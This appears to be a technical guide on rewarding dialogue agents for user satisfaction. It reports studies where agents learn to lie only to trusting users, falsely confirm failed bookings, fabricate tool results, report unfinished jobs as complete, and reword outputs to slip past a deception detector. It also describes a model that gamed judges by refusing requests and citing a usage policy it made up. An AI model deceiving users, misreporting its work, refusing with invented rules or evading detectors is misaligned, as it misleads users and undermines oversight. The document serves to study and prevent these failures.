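In this experiment, the vulnerable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the agent did not need that hint. In a follow-up with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the agent learned to tell the two groups apart by that preference. In another follow-up, the agent had no profiles and had to work out from the conversation which kind of user it was talking to. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

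A booking agent could use a similar skill to decide whom to deceive. At b = 2, honestly saying "no rooms left" loses 5 points and falsely claiming a booking loses 1. If the user asks for a confirmation email, discovers the lie and complains for three turns, the agent loses another 15 points. The lie still scores higher on average if fewer than 4 in 15 users (about 27%) check before the dialogue ends. An agent that recognises trusting users can lie only to them. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a test environment suited to studying this. Its simulated customers are more likely to check a service agent's claims against the company's policy when they have little trust in the agent.

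### Attempts to remove the harmful behaviour

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing examples of safe and unsafe replies from existing datasets into the training data. This reduced the harm only slightly, even when the examples made up 75% of it. It also improved the agents' results on standard tests, which could lead a designer to think the problem was gone.

They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before the agent learned from them. This often helped when users wanted encouragement or political agreement, but no version of the filter worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, it stopped the agent from falsely claiming to have made bookings, but the agent learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour, even though it was told that users couldn't see the error and that hiding it was deceptive.

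Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also did little to reveal the problem. Scores often barely changed after training on ratings, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

The experiments show that this behaviour can develop, but not how common it would be. The booking tool failed every time, language models supplied all the ratings, and conversations had only one or two rounds. When Williams and colleagues tried up to ten rounds, training became unstable and the agents didn't become noticeably more harmful. A real booking tool fails less often, so the agent would have fewer chances to learn to lie. But the experiment with the 2% shows that an agent can learn a special response even to an uncommon situation.

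### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are useful and that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI believes the new reward and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

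Han and colleagues' results show that adding a new reward can lower the score on an old one. Helpfulness had the same weight in all three versions, but its score fell as the weight on hearts increased.

OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the reward. The small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automatic test results were generally good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. If users' approval is part of the reward, higher approval in a trial may only show that the model has learned to win approval.

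The case is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because OpenAI published no measurements of their effect, described its explanation as an early assessment, and had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

### Tests of agents that use tools

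Language models sometimes misreport what their tools did even without further training on users' moods. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed made up values in 10.2% of cases under a neutral prompt and 14.1% under a prompt written for deployment.

How often agents made up a value depended mainly on whether the tool reported its failure. They did so in 30% to 47% of cases, depending on the prompt, when a tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, and in at most 1.2% when it returned an explicit error, such as a timeout.

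Williams and colleagues' agent learned to lie after explicit errors. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. But explicit error messages may protect users quite well until the agent learns to ignore them through training on satisfaction.

Incentives can also lead agents to deceive without any training. *DecepEval* (2026) found that in all three kinds of task it tested, agents deceived more often under incentives or pressure than under neutral conditions. One agent had to revoke someone's login credentials. It correctly noted that its tools had failed and that it didn't know whether the credentials still worked, but then reported the job as complete.

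A penalty from a fixed detector may work only for a while. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions by searching, and gave them access to a forbidden source containing the answers. When the models were rewarded only for task performance, use of the forbidden source rose from under 1% to over 99%. When the researchers added a penalty each time a fixed language model detected deception, use of the source fell at first and then rose sharply. By the end it was close to 100% for two models and 37% for the third.

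Li and colleagues explain that the agents kept trying different wordings until one got past the detector, and training then reinforced it. A dissatisfaction estimator is also a detector that sets a penalty. The number of turns it marks as dissatisfied could therefore fall at first because users are less dissatisfied, and later because it misjudges the agent's replies.

### What a simple booking agent could still learn

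Most of these agents could generate any text, but Shi and Yu's bus agent had only five actions. Many booking agents also choose from a small set of actions, and a designer writes the words for each one. Such an agent can't invent a flattering remark or a reason not to travel. The table shows which behaviours remain possible.

| Behaviour | Possible with a few fixed actions? | Which users does it work on? |
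|---|---|---|
| Claiming a booking that failed | Yes, if the agent decides when to send the confirmation message | Anyone who can't see the booking system |
| Ending the dialogue early | Yes, if the agent can say goodbye | Anyone |
| Choosing questions because the estimator favours them | Yes | Anyone |
| Talking the user out of booking | No, unless the designer has written such a message | Users who are open to persuasion |
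| Flattering the user or encouraging harmful choices | No | Mainly users who reward it |

Falsely claiming a booking is the most serious risk for a simple agent, because the agent can do it without free text or a gullible user. It is easy to prevent by having the booking software send the confirmation itself, only when a booking exists, so that the agent never has to decide whether to claim one.

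Ultes and colleagues' estimator uses the speech recogniser's confidence as one of its inputs. A yes or no is usually easier to recognise than a street name, so an agent might raise its score by asking yes-or-no questions where an open question would be quicker. The per-turn penalty would discourage this if it made the dialogue much longer. No published experiment seems to have tested whether agents do this.

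A badly chosen estimator can harm even an agent with few actions. Rojas-Barahona's restaurant agent did badly with an estimator trained on calls about buses, perhaps because the agent found dialogues that the estimator overrated or because the scores were too noisy to learn from.

Penalising dissatisfaction instead of rewarding positive reactions removes one of these problems, since the agent can't collect points for hearts or thanks. The agent still has an incentive to lie or to end the dialogue early, because it avoids the penalty whenever the user doesn't object. For example, a user who wrongly believes her room is booked has no reason to object.

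The risks grow when the agent writes its own replies, as most new agents do. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* reports that training on sentiment alone made LUSTER's replies less accurate. Such an agent can also falsely tell the user that a booking has been made, even if only the booking software can send the official confirmation. The designer then has to compare what the agent told the user with what the booking system recorded, because the user's mood during the dialogue can't show whether the two match.

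## Setting the weights and testing the trained agent

A user can leave a conversation satisfied without having booked a room, so the designer needs a definition of success that doesn't depend on user satisfaction. It is best to choose this definition before training, because afterwards the designer may be tempted to pick one that makes the agent look good. The designer can then decide how many bookings to risk losing for a given reduction in dissatisfied users, and test whether the trained agent achieves that trade-off or a worse one.

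### Deciding what the agent may not give up

*On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) gives an example in which two reasonable tests give different results. The user reported success because he got everything he asked for, but the automatic test recorded a failure because the agent never mentioned the address, which was apparently part of his assigned task.

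Automatic tests also differ in what they check. *Rewarding What Matters* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ones. *Inform* checks whether the agent offers a place that meets the user's requirements, and *Success* checks whether its replies contain every detail the user requested. In *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, a dialogue succeeds only if the agent also completes any booking the user needs. A hotel service should keep that condition and check it in the booking database. It should also count "there are no rooms left" as a success when that is true, because otherwise every full hotel will count as a failure that the agent can't avoid.

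Next, the designer lists the behaviours that no gain in satisfaction can justify, such as claiming a booking that doesn't exist or changing one without an identity check. The booking software should block as many of these behaviours as it can. For the rest, the designer can set a maximum rate, which is weaker than a block because it still allows some violations. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) scores each attempt at a task 1 if it breaks a rule and 0 if it doesn't, so the average score is the share of attempts that break the rule. The designer can require this share to stay below, say, 1%.

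### A weighted sum or a constraint?

Let S be the success rate and D the average number of dissatisfied turns per dialogue. With Shi and Yu's rewards, where success is worth 30 points more than failure, a *weighted sum* tells the agent to maximise

30S − wD,

where w is the penalty for a dissatisfied turn. (The usual per-turn cost can stay in the reward, but leaving it out keeps the formulas short.) At w = 2, one successful booking is worth 15 dissatisfied turns. Few designers could say in advance whether that is the right price.

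A *constraint* avoids the question. The designer asks for the lowest D among policies whose success rate is at least s₀, for example 85%. The usual way to solve such a problem is to write the *Lagrangian*

L(π, λ) = D(π) + λ(s₀ − S(π)), with λ ≥ 0,

where π is the policy and λ, the *multiplier*, is the price of falling short. For any fixed λ, the agent makes L as small as possible by maximising λS − D. It therefore earns λ points for a success and loses 1 point for each dissatisfied turn. After each batch of dialogues, training adjusts the multiplier:

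λ ← max(0, λ + η(s₀ − Ŝ)),

where Ŝ is the success rate in the batch and η sets the size of the step. Suppose λ is 15, η is 20 and the floor is 85%. A batch with 80% success raises λ to 16, so bookings matter more in the next round. A batch with 88% success would instead lower it to 14.4. If λ settles at a positive value, success settles at the floor.

The constraint is a weighted sum whose weight adjusts during training. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, with unlimited data, this method converges to the best policy the constraint allows.

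The main advantage of a constraint is that a manager can understand and defend a target of "at least 85% of bookings". The weight λ also changes with the agent's ability. Early in training, when most dialogues fail, λ rises and the agent mainly learns to book.

The drawback is that success above the floor adds nothing to the reward. An agent that could complete 92% of bookings may complete only 85% if that slightly reduces dissatisfaction. The floor also applies to an average, so the agent could meet it by serving easy customers well and abandoning rude ones, unless each group has its own floor. And if no policy can reach the floor, λ keeps rising until dissatisfaction hardly affects training. *Constrained Federated Reinforcement Learning for Secure Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2026) sets a floor on the success rate of computing tasks sent from vehicles, and limits this problem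 by capping the multiplier.

### Constraints in dialogue agents

The closest published test is in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Its agent handles complaints about food deliveries. It maximises the satisfaction of simulated customers, but it may give vouchers in no more than 30% of dialogues.

The simple update of λ tends to overshoot, so Gao and colleagues used a *PID controller*, a standard engineering method. It adjusts λ according to the current excess over the limit, the excess accumulated so far, and how fast the excess is changing. They compared four versions of the smaller of their two agents.

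| Penalty for giving a voucher | Dialogues with a voucher | Satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| Adjusted by a simple update | 34.5% | Not reported |
| Adjusted by the PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

The fixed penalty made the agent stingier than necessary, and customers were less satisfied. But Gao and colleagues report only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might also have brought the agent close to 30%. Even the best version slightly exceeded the limit. The experiment shows that an adjustable penalty can bring a dialogue agent close to a target, but not that it works better than a well-chosen fixed one.

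Han and colleagues suggest a constraint for their chatbot, which had learned to say goodbye too often. They would optimise for hearts while requiring a high helpfulness score, instead of adding the two scores. They expect that a helpfulness model would give a high score to a goodbye when the user is about to leave, but not to one in every reply. They have not tested this. An agent could also learn to get high scores from the helpfulness estimator without being helpful, so a booking service would do better to base its constraint on the database.

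The way rewards are standardised can upset either method. Many language-model agents standardise them across several attempts, as LUSTER does with its emotion scores. Girgis and colleagues show that if the designer adds the rewards together before this step, changing one reward's weight also changes the influence of the others. Suppose the task reward has a standard deviation of 10, the penalty has one of 1, and the two are unrelated. Raising the penalty's weight from 1 to 10 raises the standard deviation of the sum from about 10 to 14, so the task reward's influence falls by almost 30% even though its weight stays the same.

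To fix this, they standardise each reward separately and then add them. This made training more stable in their tests on a grid game, driving and mathematics. It has a drawback when dissatisfaction is rare, because dividing by a small standard deviation exaggerates slight differences between replies.

For most booking agents, I would start with a weighted sum and try several weights to see how many bookings are lost for each improvement in mood. A constraint makes more sense when a contract fixes the floor or training is slow. Feng and colleagues needed 40 hours per run. At that rate, five weights with five runs each would take 1,000 hours on one graphics card, while five runs with a constraint would take 200.

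### Limiting how far training can move the agent

Designers of language-model agents usually add a penalty for drifting away from a *reference policy*, normally the agent as it was before reinforcement learning. The agent then maximises

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the average of log(π(reply) / π_ref(reply)) over the replies that the trained agent writes. It is zero if the agent hasn't changed, and it grows as the agent favours replies that the reference policy would rarely give. The weight β sets how strongly the penalty holds the agent back. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for it, which is that an agent maximising a learned reward alone may exploit the reward's errors. Du and colleagues use this penalty in a task-oriented agent and adjust β during training.

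The false booking shows how much protection this gives. *GARDO* (2025), which concerns image generators, sets out the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Applied to two replies, it is

π(lie) / π(truth) = π_ref(lie) / π_ref(truth) × exp((r_lie − r_truth) / β).

Under Feng and colleagues' reward with b = 2, the lie scores −1 and the truth −5, a difference of 4 points. The table covers only the case where the agent chooses between these two replies.

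| β | False claims if the reference policy lies in 0.1% of cases | False claims if it lies in 14% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7% | 55% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 99.8% |

A strong penalty keeps lies fairly rare if the reference policy rarely lies, but it does much less if that policy already lies often. Agents in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* invented values about 14% of the time under a deployment prompt.

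The penalty also discourages good new habits as strongly as bad ones. If the reference policy seldom offers the next free night, the penalty suppresses that offer even if it would earn 4 points more. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without repairing it. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned its goodbyes despite a KL penalty.

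A low average KL doesn't show that the agent is safe either. If one dialogue in 100 involves a full hotel, and the agent goes from lying in one in 1,000 of those dialogues to lying in all of them, the average KL per dialogue rises by only about 0.07. A harmless change of tone in every reply could easily raise it more.

### Trying several weights

To sweep the weight, the designer trains the agent with several values of w and keeps everything else the same. Doubling the value each time covers a wide range with few runs. The numbers below are invented to illustrate possible results. In this example, a success earns 30 points more than a failure, and each turn subtracts 1 point.

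| Penalty per dissatisfied turn (w) | Success | Dissatisfied turns per dialogue | Turns per dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 1.20 | 8.0 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.80 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 85% | 0.60 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.45 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 66% | 0.30 | 3.8 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes 40 dissatisfied turns per 100 dialogues without losing a booking. Raising it from 1 to 2 removes another 20 but loses one booking. From 2 to 4, the agent avoids 15 more dissatisfied turns but loses five bookings, which is three turns avoided per booking lost. From 4 to 8, it avoids another 15 but loses 14 bookings.

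In the last row, dissatisfied turns per dialogue have fallen by a third, but only because the dialogues are shorter, as the length column shows. Dissatisfied turns now make up 7.9% of all turns, up from 6.3% at w = 4.

With a floor of 85%, w = 2 just qualifies, but a slightly unlucky training run would put it below. It is safer to choose w = 1 or do a further run at w = 1.5. Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017) followed a similar rule in *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, where they balanced success against length in six tasks. As the weight on success rose, the success rate climbed and then levelled off, and they picked a weight near, but not on, the edge of this plateau.

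They also trained a single agent that receives the weights as an input, drawing new weights at random for each training dialogue. They could then test this agent at nine settings. This took 3,000 training dialogues per task, compared with 9,000 for training a separate agent for each weight.

Compared with the standard success reward of 20, the chosen weights raised the success rate by 2.7 to 10 percentage points in five of the tasks. In the sixth, finding restaurants in Cambridge, the shortcut gave a wrong estimate of the plateau, so the researchers lowered the success reward to 14, and the success rate fell from 88.8% to 86.2%. They point out that a minimum weight on success would have prevented this.

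LUSTER's results with Llama and Phi suggest that the best weight for one agent may not suit another. The designer should run the final test on new dialogues, because the weight that scored best in the sweep probably did so partly by chance.

### Control runs

An agent trained with the penalty may do better than one trained without it for reasons unrelated to the user's feelings. Four comparisons help to test for this, and every agent in them should have the same inputs, the same choice of tones and the same number of training runs.

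- *A constant cost of the same size.* At w = 2 in the invented table, the penalty averages 1.2 points per dialogue, or about 0.15 per turn. The control agent pays 1.15 points for every turn instead of 1. If it does equally well, the benefit came from hurrying. The average penalty changes as the agent learns, so the designer should update the constant from the records of the real run.
- *Shuffled signals.* Each turn receives the penalty from the same-numbered turn of another dialogue. This preserves the size and timing of the penalties but removes the link to what the agent did. Shi and Yu's random samples came close to this control, and they produced most of the gain.
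- *A second estimator that plays no part in training.* It should have a different design and different training data, so that it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.
- *Ratings from people who used the agent.* They should not know which version they had, and they should rate it again after learning whether the booking was right.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, show that a second estimator is useful but has limits. They trained language models on the scores of small judges, then scored the results with a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b. With small judges that gave a score immediately, the training score kept rising while the larger judge's score began to fall, a problem the training score alone would not have revealed. A KL penalty did not improve the results.

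When the small judges reasoned before scoring, the larger judge's scores rose too, but one model had earned its high scores with a trick. It had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and declare its own refusal appropriate. The larger judge had supplied the examples that trained the small ones, so it may have shared their weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training and preferred the model to the baseline about 90% of the time in a creative-writing test. A second estimator can therefore reveal a problem, but high scores from it don't show that people would be satisfied.

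### Tests for known failures

Average scores can hide failures that occur only in certain dialogues, so the designer should create those dialogues on purpose.

| Test | Set-up | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news | The hotel is full, or the booking tool fails | False claims, evasions and honest answers with an alternative |
| Users who never complain | The same goals given to a user who complains and one who doesn't | Repeated questions and success for each |
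| Users who leave | Simulated users with different amounts of patience | Bookings and walk-outs among everyone who started |
| Claims and records | Any dialogue | Statements that the booking database contradicts |

In tests where the agent has to give the user bad news, some tool failures should return an explicit error and others should fail silently, because agents handle the two very differently. An agent passes if it tells the truth, however the user reacts.

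Testing the agent with silent users, who don't complain, shows whether it avoids mistakes only when someone objects. If it repeats questions more often to silent users than to users who complain, it has learned to avoid complaints rather than the mistakes that cause them. To calculate the share of users who leave, the designer should divide by the number who started the dialogue, not the number who finished it.

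Checking claims requires the database as well as the transcript. LUSTER's concept error rate isn't enough, because it counts no error when a reply faithfully reports a wrong action. Gao and colleagues score communication and the database separately on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. On its airline tasks, their smaller agent passed the communication check in 82% of cases and the database check in 28%, so in at least 54% of cases it passed the first and failed the second.

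### How many dialogues are enough?

Suppose the old agent succeeds in 85% of dialogues and the designer wants to know whether the penalty has lowered this to 80%. Two numbers set the standard of proof. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The *power*, usually 80%, is the chance of finding a real difference of the given size. The number of dialogues needed for each agent is about

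n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance and 0.84 to 80% power. Here that gives

7.84 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 900.

Detecting a drop to 75% would take about 250 dialogues per agent, but detecting a drop to 83% would take about 5,300. Confirming the small difference in reported success between the two versions of LUSTER would take around 1,550 ratings per version, more than 15 times as many as the developers had.

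Measuring rare reactions takes far more data. Han and colleagues found a 9.7% increase in hearts, but even with a million prompts per version, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 19%.

A result that isn't significant doesn't show that the penalty is harmless, so the designer should look at the confidence interval. If each agent succeeds in 85% of 900 dialogues, the interval for the difference between their success rates runs from −3.3 to +3.3 percentage points. The designer can then rule out a drop of 5 points but not one of 2.

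If a failure that should never happen does not occur in n dialogues, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. An agent that makes no false claims in 300 bad-news dialogues might still make them in 1% of such dialogues. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the designer needs about 3,000 bad-news dialogues without a false claim, which is practical only in simulation.

All these figures apply to one trained agent. Another training run with the same reward may turn out quite differently, as Rojas-Barahona's restaurant agents did, so 900 dialogues with a single agent provide little evidence about the reward. The designer should train at least five agents per reward and compare each reward's average results across runs.

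### When to stop training

The designer should save the agent at regular intervals and test every saved version with the second estimator and some of them with people. The clearest reason to stop training is that estimated satisfaction keeps rising while human ratings stay level or fall. Small differences in the ratings may be due to chance, though. If individual ratings on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, two versions with 100 ratings each must differ by about 0.28 for the difference to be significant.

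Other warning signs are cheaper to monitor:

- The training estimator's score rises while the second estimator's score falls.
- Users report more successes, but the database doesn't contain more correct bookings.
- Dissatisfied turns become rarer while walk-outs, early goodbyes or transfers to staff become more common.
- Success stays below the floor even though the multiplier has reached its cap.
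- One phrase spreads quickly through the replies.

Training should stop immediately if the agent makes a false claim about a booking, even if every average is improving. For the other signs, it is sensible to repeat the test once on new dialogues before acting.

The designer should then return to the last version of the agent that passed and read the dialogues in which the two estimators disagree most, since these are likely to contain whatever the agent has learned to exploit. If the designer only lowered the weight, the agent would keep learning the same exploit, but more slowly. People need to label those dialogues to retrain the estimator, and the agent's training can then restart from the earlier version with the corrected estimator.
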